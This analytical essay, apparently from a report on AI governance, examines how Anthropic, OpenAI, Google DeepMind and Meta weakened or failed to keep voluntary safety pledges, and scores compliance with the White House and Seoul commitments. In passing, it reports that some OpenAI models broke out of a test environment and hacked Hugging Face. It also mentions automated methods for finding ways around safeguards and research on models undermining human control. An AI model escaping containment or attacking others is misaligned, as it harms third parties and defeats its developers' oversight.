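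The goals that Anthropic kept offer a little more evidence. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026, almost three months before its target date of 1 January 2027, the company met its goal of developing an automated method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards. The method had to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. The company also met the level 3 requirements in 2025, at what it called "reasonable costs". Meeting affordable commitments while withdrawing the most expensive one fits a strategic decision better than disorganisation, but it also fits the company's own account that it dropped only the promise that made no sense to keep unilaterally.

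### The penalty

Anthropic forfeited nothing when it changed the policy, because it had put up no collateral. The policy also set no financial penalty for a breach. The 2024 version let employees report a breach anonymously and committed the company to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". In 2023 Anthropic had promised to keep its finances ready for a pause, but it would have kept that money whether it paused or not.

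Reputation is the remaining possible deterrent. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company had given the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they were less troubled than they might have been, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Dropping a pledge does less damage to a developer's reputation when informed observers already doubted it.

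The most prominent criticism came nine months later, on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision.

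Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time the next day. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, more than four times its valuation in February. Investors supplied more money than any company had ever raised in an initial offering, despite any damage the broken or withdrawn promise had done to Anthropic's reputation.

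The offering is weaker evidence of the penalty's size than it looks. Investors had known about the February decision for nine months, so the first-day price could not reveal their reaction to it. One per cent of $1.75 trillion is $17.5 billion, more than Anthropic's annual rate of revenue in February. A loss of that size would be a heavy penalty by most standards, but nobody could detect it within a 17% rise. Some investors may have valued the company more highly because it could no longer be held to a pause. A share price also does not directly measure what researchers think when deciding whether to join the company, and much of the damage may be to recruitment, because Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI risk.

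### Was it a default?

Anthropic does not appear to have defaulted in the sense used for debt, because its pledge had not yet required a pause. It had its level 3 safeguards in place, and in February it announced that it was restructuring the policy, before it had reached the higher levels. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and since 2024 the rival clause had also allowed it to lower its safeguards without an amendment.

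Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it on similar grounds. He had always thought of the original policy as a first attempt, and would have disagreed that only its details would change. He had hoped voluntary policies like this one would lead to regulation that bound every developer, but he now thought sufficient regulation unlikely. His 2024 paper on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment had suggested that companies include escape clauses for when a less careful rival was close to overtaking them.

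Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, had suspected Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer assurance that it would not push forward the state of AI capabilities. When he raised this with employees, he recalled, they told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy, unlike that assurance, was an explicit and binding commitment, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He argued that a company has not committed itself to pause under certain conditions if it can change those conditions whenever it likes. If Anthropic thought it could do so, he argued, it should have called the policy an internal document published for transparency.

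Other critics wrote that people had relied on the promise, for example in deciding where to work. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specific examples anyone had given of who had promised what to whom. One was a 2023 defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger replied that he had been answering the complaint that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear. He said that the text made them clear, and that he had not claimed the text would never change. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not later abandon, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

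Under contract law, a promise can sometimes be broken before it falls due. In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), a traveller hired a courier for a tour starting in June, then told him in May that he was no longer needed, and an English court allowed the courier to sue at once. On this reasoning, Anthropic could have broken its promise in February 2026 even though no pause was due. But courts also treat a promise as "illusory" if the person making it can cancel it at will. If Anthropic could withdraw the pause whenever it wanted, Habryka is right that it had never committed itself, and it therefore could not have defaulted.

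The policy falls between these two cases. Anthropic could change it, but only with its board's approval and after consulting the Trust. It had also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and removing the central commitment was a bigger change than that. Anyone who knew only the 2023 text had good reason to feel misled, and Habryka had even more reason if employees told him what he recalls. People who read version 2.0 have a weaker complaint because it included the rival clause, though few readers would expect the most important limit on a promise to be in a footnote.

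Anthropic is best described as having withdrawn its obligation before it fell due, thereby avoiding the burden that might later have tempted it to default. If it had put up a deposit in 2023 that it would lose only on breach, it could have taken back the full deposit in February 2026.

### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

Karnofsky had another reason for the change, and it is a bigger problem for proposals to attach penalties to pledges. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very burdensome safeguards or to pause. Anthropic ran and interpreted the tests itself, and the results were often ambiguous. Its staff therefore had a reason to decide that the model had not crossed the threshold, and the public would get a misleading picture of the risk.

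Williams and Freund found a similar problem in the rival clause. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause when necessary, but fall behind as a result. It could keep the commitment and invoke the rival clause when the time came, but it would then be tempted to argue that its models added little to the overall risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that the company would not follow in practice.

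Williams and Freund's approval was qualified, because they expected that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that a Risk Report that admits to a serious danger while justifying deployment would not alarm people the way a pause would. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain level of capability.

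Anthropic could also have dealt with the bad incentive by keeping the pause and letting someone else decide when it began. It argued in February that no well-established organisations or procedures existed for outside review of its Risk Reports, and deciding when a company must stop training would require even more trust in the reviewer. That is a serious practical difficulty, but removing the consequence of a finding to make the finding more honest gives up a lot, because the consequence was the purpose of the policy.

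### The threshold of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its existing models had shown. In a document dated the day before and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Five days before the filing, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an outside estimate, from METR, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain probably coming from AI itself.

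Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which squares the annual gain because progress compounds. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, they would improve by a factor of 81 at the doubled rate.

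The 2024 version used the same idea with a fixed baseline. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a doubled rate would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold a year. The newer version compares the current rate with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. No published figure shows whether Anthropic's progress in 2026 would have crossed the older threshold. The older version also counted projected increases, so a forecast could have been enough to cross it.

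If it had, version 2.1 would have required at least enough security to stop state-level adversaries from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic also expected to have to make a positive case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level. It had promised to specify the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold, and not to train or deploy such a model without them. In version 3.4, protection against the world's best-resourced attackers is still a subject for "moonshot" research projects, which suggests that Anthropic did not have it. The company would then have had to pause before training its next generation of models, find interim measures that gave the same protection, or invoke the rival clause and say publicly that it was lowering its safeguards.

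The current policy requires much less at the same point. Anthropic must complete those research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and examine its models systematically for bad behaviour. It must also test its safeguards better than its bug bounty participants can. In October it had already reported meeting this standard for biological weapons. Its Risk Reports must cover this work, and at least one independent outside party must review them. Anthropic does not have to stop training in the meantime. It would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that it led all its competitors, or strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models had strong safeguards.

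Karnofsky's argument about incentives fits what happened. Once declaring that it had met the threshold no longer risked stopping its research, Anthropic did so based on a forecast, without waiting for a model that clearly qualified. But the announcement appeared in a share prospectus, where a company can be liable to investors for a misleading statement, and in an earlier version Anthropic had already warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Fear of a lawsuit may have encouraged candour as much as the softer policy did. A deposit on a pause pledge would give a developer more reason to find that it had crossed no threshold, because the opposite finding would put its money at risk as well as its research. Such a deposit would need an outside judge of whether the threshold had been met, or a separate penalty for concealing the evidence.

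## Unmet and rewritten pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's pledge to pause depended on test results that its own staff had to interpret. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of its computing power for safety research, a commitment that didn't depend on any test. By most accounts it used far less. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also published pledges to stop developing models that become too dangerous, and all three have since loosened them.

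### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute is computing power, mainly from specialised chips. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

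The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team's computing power came from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. A 2026 New Yorker report, relayed by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

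No other pledge by an AI developer makes it so easy to tell whether the company could have kept it. OpenAI had promised a fixed share of the chips it already held, over a stated period, and delivering them required no new technique or cooperation from rivals. Its managers divided up the chips every quarter and could have assigned a fifth of them to the team. Many of those chips were presumably in use serving customers or training the next model, so reassigning them would have been expensive but still possible.

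The burden also shrank over time, because OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023 and kept acquiring more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 5% of the new total.

The promise was imprecise, however. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years with most of the total in the fourth. The last reading would have entitled the team to only 1% to 2% of the original stock in its first year, which is about what The New Yorker reported. OpenAI also pledged the computing to a research problem rather than to a specific team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so their work on the same problem might count too. The four years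 do not end until July 2027.

OpenAI could therefore argue that it has not yet broken its word. That is hard to believe, because it disbanded the team in the first year, and managers who planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year would probably have told the people who kept asking for it. But a court would have to settle all these questions before enforcing the pledge, and so would anyone holding a deposit as collateral for it. The forfeiture terms would need to specify the stock of computing power the pledge is measured against, the amount due each year and the work that counts toward it.

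The refusals suggest that OpenAI weighed the costs of keeping its promise rather than breaking it through neglect, since the team asked for chips and managers decided to use them for something else. Internal politics may explain part of the refusals. In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage grew worse after this. Another said that it had existed from the start, which fits cost better than the quarrel as an explanation.

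### What OpenAI lost by it

OpenAI paid no financial penalty and had put up no collateral, but it did lose staff. When Leike left, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months, though they came from several teams and did not necessarily leave because of the computing pledge.

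OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones, and the passages Kahn quotes do not address the 20%. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that the team's work would continue within OpenAI's broader research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in that arrangement but thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority.

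The money at risk belonged to OpenAI's employees. Kahn reports that those who left had to sign an agreement letting the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it, and that anyone who refused to sign would also lose the shares. The shares were a hostage in Raub's sense, and they deterred people who knew about a broken pledge from talking about it. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their shares. Such silence lowers *R*, the developer's other losses from a breach, because customers and recruits can't react to a breach they never hear about. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

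Little more has emerged in court about OpenAI's computing pledge. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over what he saw as the betrayal of its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term" (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, 2026). But the judge warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict was about the mission, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

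### How the pledges to halt changed

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published its *AI Safety Index*, a comparison of nine AI companies. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. The companies' own documents largely support this, but some changes were larger than others.

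OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under that version, it would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI rated models after applying safeguards, so a dangerous model could still qualify for release if its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI would also stop developing any model still rated "critical", the highest level, after safeguards.

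Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect on 15 April 2025. OpenAI now rates a model's capabilities, and may release one with "High" capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, the framework still requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributed the clause to growing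 competitive pressure.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, listed by date in its *Frontier Safety*. In the first, from 17 May 2024, the company pledged to either "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps, such as more precise testing, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). Version 2.0, from 4 February 2025, added that the company's use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers "adopt similar protocols" (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). This clause is looser than OpenAI's clause about rivals because Google DeepMind can rely on it even if no competitor has released anything dangerous.

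Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 22 September 2025, covers the risk that a model might undermine human control, but it describes the thresholds for this risk as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and attaches no explicit limit on acceptable risk to them. The company can hardly break a pledge of that kind. The newest version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by frontierrisk, reports that the update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals. The commentary approved of the update overall but found its new section on governance thin. A developer can strengthen its safeguards while weakening its promise to stop without them, and one of the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had by then effectively voided its earlier commitments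 to pause.

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of several listed catastrophes if Meta could not reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" could free Meta from this promise once a competitor had released a model that enabled the same attack. The institute found that Meta's newer framework describes risks in more detail, but the institute's reviewers complained that Meta had retreated from its commitments to pause, did not disclose its thresholds and gave its board no power over deployment decisions.

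Like Anthropic, the three companies changed their pledges before any duty to halt had arisen, so none of these revisions is a strategic default.

### How the panel graded the companies

Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, compared with a B− for Anthropic. Across all six subjects, OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+). The index lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

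The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several people who share its concerns. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's survey, though not in their safety framework grades. Reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lost pause pledges affected the grades.

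These are good reasons to treat the grades as informed opinion, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a document. Some panel members make claims that go further than the documents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies now plan to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's clause, however, rules out any adjustment that would meaningfully increase the overall risk, though OpenAI itself judges whether an adjustment would do so.

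### OpenAI's halt falls due

Two months after the panel's evidence ended, OpenAI had to decide whether to apply its own pledge. In July 2026, some of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs and some training of Astra continued under stricter security, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time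 the company had paused parts of its development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to a pause at this threshold.

OpenAI therefore seems to have kept its pledge at least in part, even though it had no collateral to lose. The pledge was probably not the reason. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI had made its finding about Astra. OpenAI's models had also just attacked other businesses, which gave it plenty of reasons to stop and fix its security regardless of the pledge. Under the clause, the halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company can decide when it ends.

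OpenAI wrote that keeping the pledge brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as what it was monitoring. But two weeks of partial delay was a far smaller burden than the open-ended pause that the old pledges seemed to envisage. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

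OpenAI also announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Revising a pledge just as it starts to apply is a reason for concern, but the new version may be stricter, since OpenAI wants it to cover dangers that arise during training as well as after release. There is also a dispute about who applies the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

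On 18 November OpenAI published safeguards for each stage from training to public release. It trains models without an internet connection and can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The ability to stop jobs quickly makes a halt easier to carry out, but it doesn't oblige anyone to order one.

### When a rival clause keeps both companies to their pledge

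One of the institute's reviewers argued that rival clauses encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI has argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A simple game shows how both could be right.

Suppose two developers, North and South, have each pledged to hold back their most dangerous models. Their quarterly profits, in millions of dollars, depend on who keeps the pledge. North's profit comes first in each cell.

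| | South keeps | South breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps** | 60, 60 | 0, 80 |
| **North breaks** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

If North and South play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. North does better by breaking its pledge whatever South does. It earns $80 million instead of $60 million if South keeps its pledge, and $30 million instead of nothing if South breaks it. The same is true of South, so both break their pledges and earn $30 million each, half of what they would have earned by keeping them.

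Now suppose the game repeats every quarter, with a 10% chance each time that it ends, perhaps because one company has gained an unbeatable lead, so that it lasts ten quarters on average. If South keeps its pledge unconditionally, North can expect $800 million from breaking its own pledge and $600 million from keeping it, so South's restraint gives North no incentive to keep its pledge.

A rival clause changes North's calculation. If South notices a breach after one quarter and then abandons its own pledge for good, North earns $80 million in the first quarter and can expect nine more quarters at $30 million each. The total is $350 million, well below the $600 million from keeping the pledge. If South is in the same position, each company keeps its pledge for as long as the other does.

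The result depends on how quickly each can detect a breach. Let *δ* be the chance that the game continues from one quarter to the next, and *d* the number of quarters before the other company responds. With these payoffs, keeping the pledge is better when

*δ*^*d* > 0.4.

With a 90% chance of continuing, restraint is stable if each company responds within eight quarters. With a 50% chance, each must respond within one quarter, and below 40% even that is too slow. A rival clause is therefore of little use between companies that expect the next few months to decide who wins.

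### When it gives both an excuse to leave

The same payoffs have another stable outcome, in which both companies break their pledges. If each expects the other to break its pledge, each does better by breaking its own, because it gets $30 million instead of nothing. A rival clause then makes leaving more attractive. A company that invokes an exemption probably loses less trust than one that simply breaks its word, so the clause lowers *R* for both.

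Companies that are already racing also need someone to stop first. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither promised to move first. If North and South each promise to stop when the other does, both can keep going indefinitely, even if they are sincere.

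Mistakes can also end an arrangement that suits both sides. Suppose each company has a 5% chance every quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has broken its pledge. The chance that neither makes this mistake in a year is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the arrangement has about a one-in-three chance of collapsing within a year even if both are honest. The risk is higher if a company already wants to leave and interprets doubtful evidence to suit itself.

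Four of the nine companies in the index have no published safety framework, so if North and South could leave whenever any competitor failed to take similar precautions, they might be free to leave from the first day. OpenAI's clause limits this problem by requiring the company to stay more protective than the careless rival. Suppose North and South both have safeguards of strength 10, and a third developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards of strength 2. Under a clause like OpenAI's, North and South could each drop to 3 but no lower, even if the other had already dropped. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, like Anthropic's rival clause of 2024, set no such minimum.

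### What each company must be able to see

To apply a rival clause fairly, a developer must know whether its competitor's model has crossed a comparable threshold, what safeguards it has and, if the pledge covers training, whether training has stopped. OpenAI's trigger is the release of a model, which is public, so outsiders can at least partly check it. Training happens inside a company's own data centres, so a rival could break a pause for months before anyone else knew.

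The institute, which relied mainly on public information, also could not verify the companies' claims. It found that almost none of them obtained truly independent reviews of their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished testing only after a period of broad use within the company, and a competitor would have learned of any problem even later.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that developers should start building tools to coordinate their pace across companies and countries. OpenAI has since proposed that developers judge whether a model has reached an agreed threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and has published how its own scores have changed. Rivals could compare these scores if everyone reported them honestly. But perplexity measures a model's capabilities, not its safeguards, and OpenAI has not specified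 the threshold or how a developer would pass the accompanying safety check. Joint deposits could make it costly to be the first to leave an agreement, but someone would still have to determine which developer left first.

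## Compliance with the White House and Seoul commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each wrote their own safety framework, which makes their pledges hard to compare. Governments have also asked many companies to sign the same promises. Sixteen companies signed a set that the White House first announced in July 2023, and twenty have signed the commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Because the wording is the same for each signatory, we can check whether companies keep the easy promises and break the demanding ones, as strategic default predicts.

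### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have experts attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, offer bug bounties, and label AI-generated audio and images. They would also publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they would do all this until regulation on the same issues came into force.

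At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The signatories also reaffirmed most of the White House commitments. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the original sixteen signatories the week before the Paris summit.

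Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments carried a penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that nobody was assigned to monitor whether companies kept the White House commitments. Breaking a pledge may still hurt a company in court. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, notes that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do, so a widely adopted pledge can help define reasonable care. This adds to *R* only if someone is harmed and sues.

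### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: storing the weights securely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, gathered up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, so a company that published nothing on the subject got zero. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled their disagreements.

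The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple, which had signed five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September.

Signing early probably doesn't explain the difference. Inflection was in the first group but scored only 37%. The other six in that group belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74%. Most of these six are far richer than the companies that scored lower. Some of the lower-scoring companies may have lacked the staff to do everything they had promised. If so, part of the shortfall is closer to inability default than to strategic default, although even a small company can publish a page describing what it does.

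### Does compliance fall as cost rises?

The table lists some of the indicators. Wang and colleagues did not measure cost, so the second and third columns are rough judgements.

| Promise | Likely cost | Easy to see from outside? | Companies credited (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | Low | Yes | 16 |
| Report what models can do | Low | Yes | 16 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | Moderate | No | 9 |
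| Report safety evaluations | Moderate | Yes | 5 |
| Red-team for every listed danger | High | Partly | 2 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | High | No | 1 or 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Low | Yes | 0 |

Apart from the last row, companies did less on the more burdensome commitments. All sixteen got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Weight security, which can require expensive facilities and slow down researchers, had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. The paper also gives this figure as 23%, because Palantir has full marks in the detailed tables but none in the text.

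However, the scoring exaggerates the contrast. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. Companies that develop few models of their own seem to have received no similar allowance on weight security. It is fairer to compare scores among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, since they all train large models and could afford to protect them. They averaged 44% on weight security, still the lowest of their eight scores, and 81% on public reporting.

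Expensive promises also tend to be harder to check from outside, which could produce the same pattern. A company may say little about how it guards its weights, for example, because the details would help a thief. Suppose 60% of companies keep a cheap promise and the same share keep an expensive one. If 90% of those that keep the cheap promise publish evidence of it, but only 30% of those that keep the expensive one do, the scores will be 54% and 18%. Wang and colleagues accept that companies have reasons for secrecy, but note that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so others could probably disclose more.

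All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Companies keep both promises by publishing something, so secrecy about compliance cannot explain the gap. Reporting capabilities is good advertising, whereas reporting safety evaluations means running tests and possibly publishing embarrassing results. The extra work and risk of embarrassment are plausible reasons for the gap, though some smaller companies may not have been able to run the tests.

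Strategic default explains the scores on other visible promises less well. A bug bounty has to be publicized to work and costs a large company little, yet companies averaged just 34% on this commitment, and half scored zero. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which must be one of the least expensive promises to keep. Neglect or strict scoring explains these results better than strategy does. The scores therefore give some support to strategic default, mainly through the gap between reporting capabilities and reporting safety evaluations, but they don't show that cost is the main reason for non-compliance.

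### Who published a framework after Seoul

In the most recent full count, from December 2025, METR found that twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework. These were ten of the original sixteen, plus Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) also counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment.

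In a later check of fewer companies, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act, even without a penalty. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, noted that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had just released frameworks. Publishing a framework is fairly easy, and anyone can see which companies missed the deadline.

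The eight companies that did not publish probably could have, since IBM and Samsung have far more staff than Magic, a start-up that did. Some may have thought the promise did not apply to them, because the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Others may not have believed in the promise. The institute notes that Mistral's chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". A company might also prefer not to publish a standard that others could later accuse it of breaking, especially now that California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks.

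The companies also promised more than publishing a framework. The Seoul text covers halting both development and deployment, but in METR's comparison only six of the twelve frameworks had conditions for both. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores suggest that a company could meet the deadline without committing itself to much, though they don't measure compliance, because the companies did not promise at Seoul to match the standards of those industries.

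### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics saw this as a violation of both the White House and the Seoul commitments. The card appeared 22 days later, on 16 April. The six-page card did not mention outside testing, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Twelve days later, Google added a mention of outside testers but did not name them.

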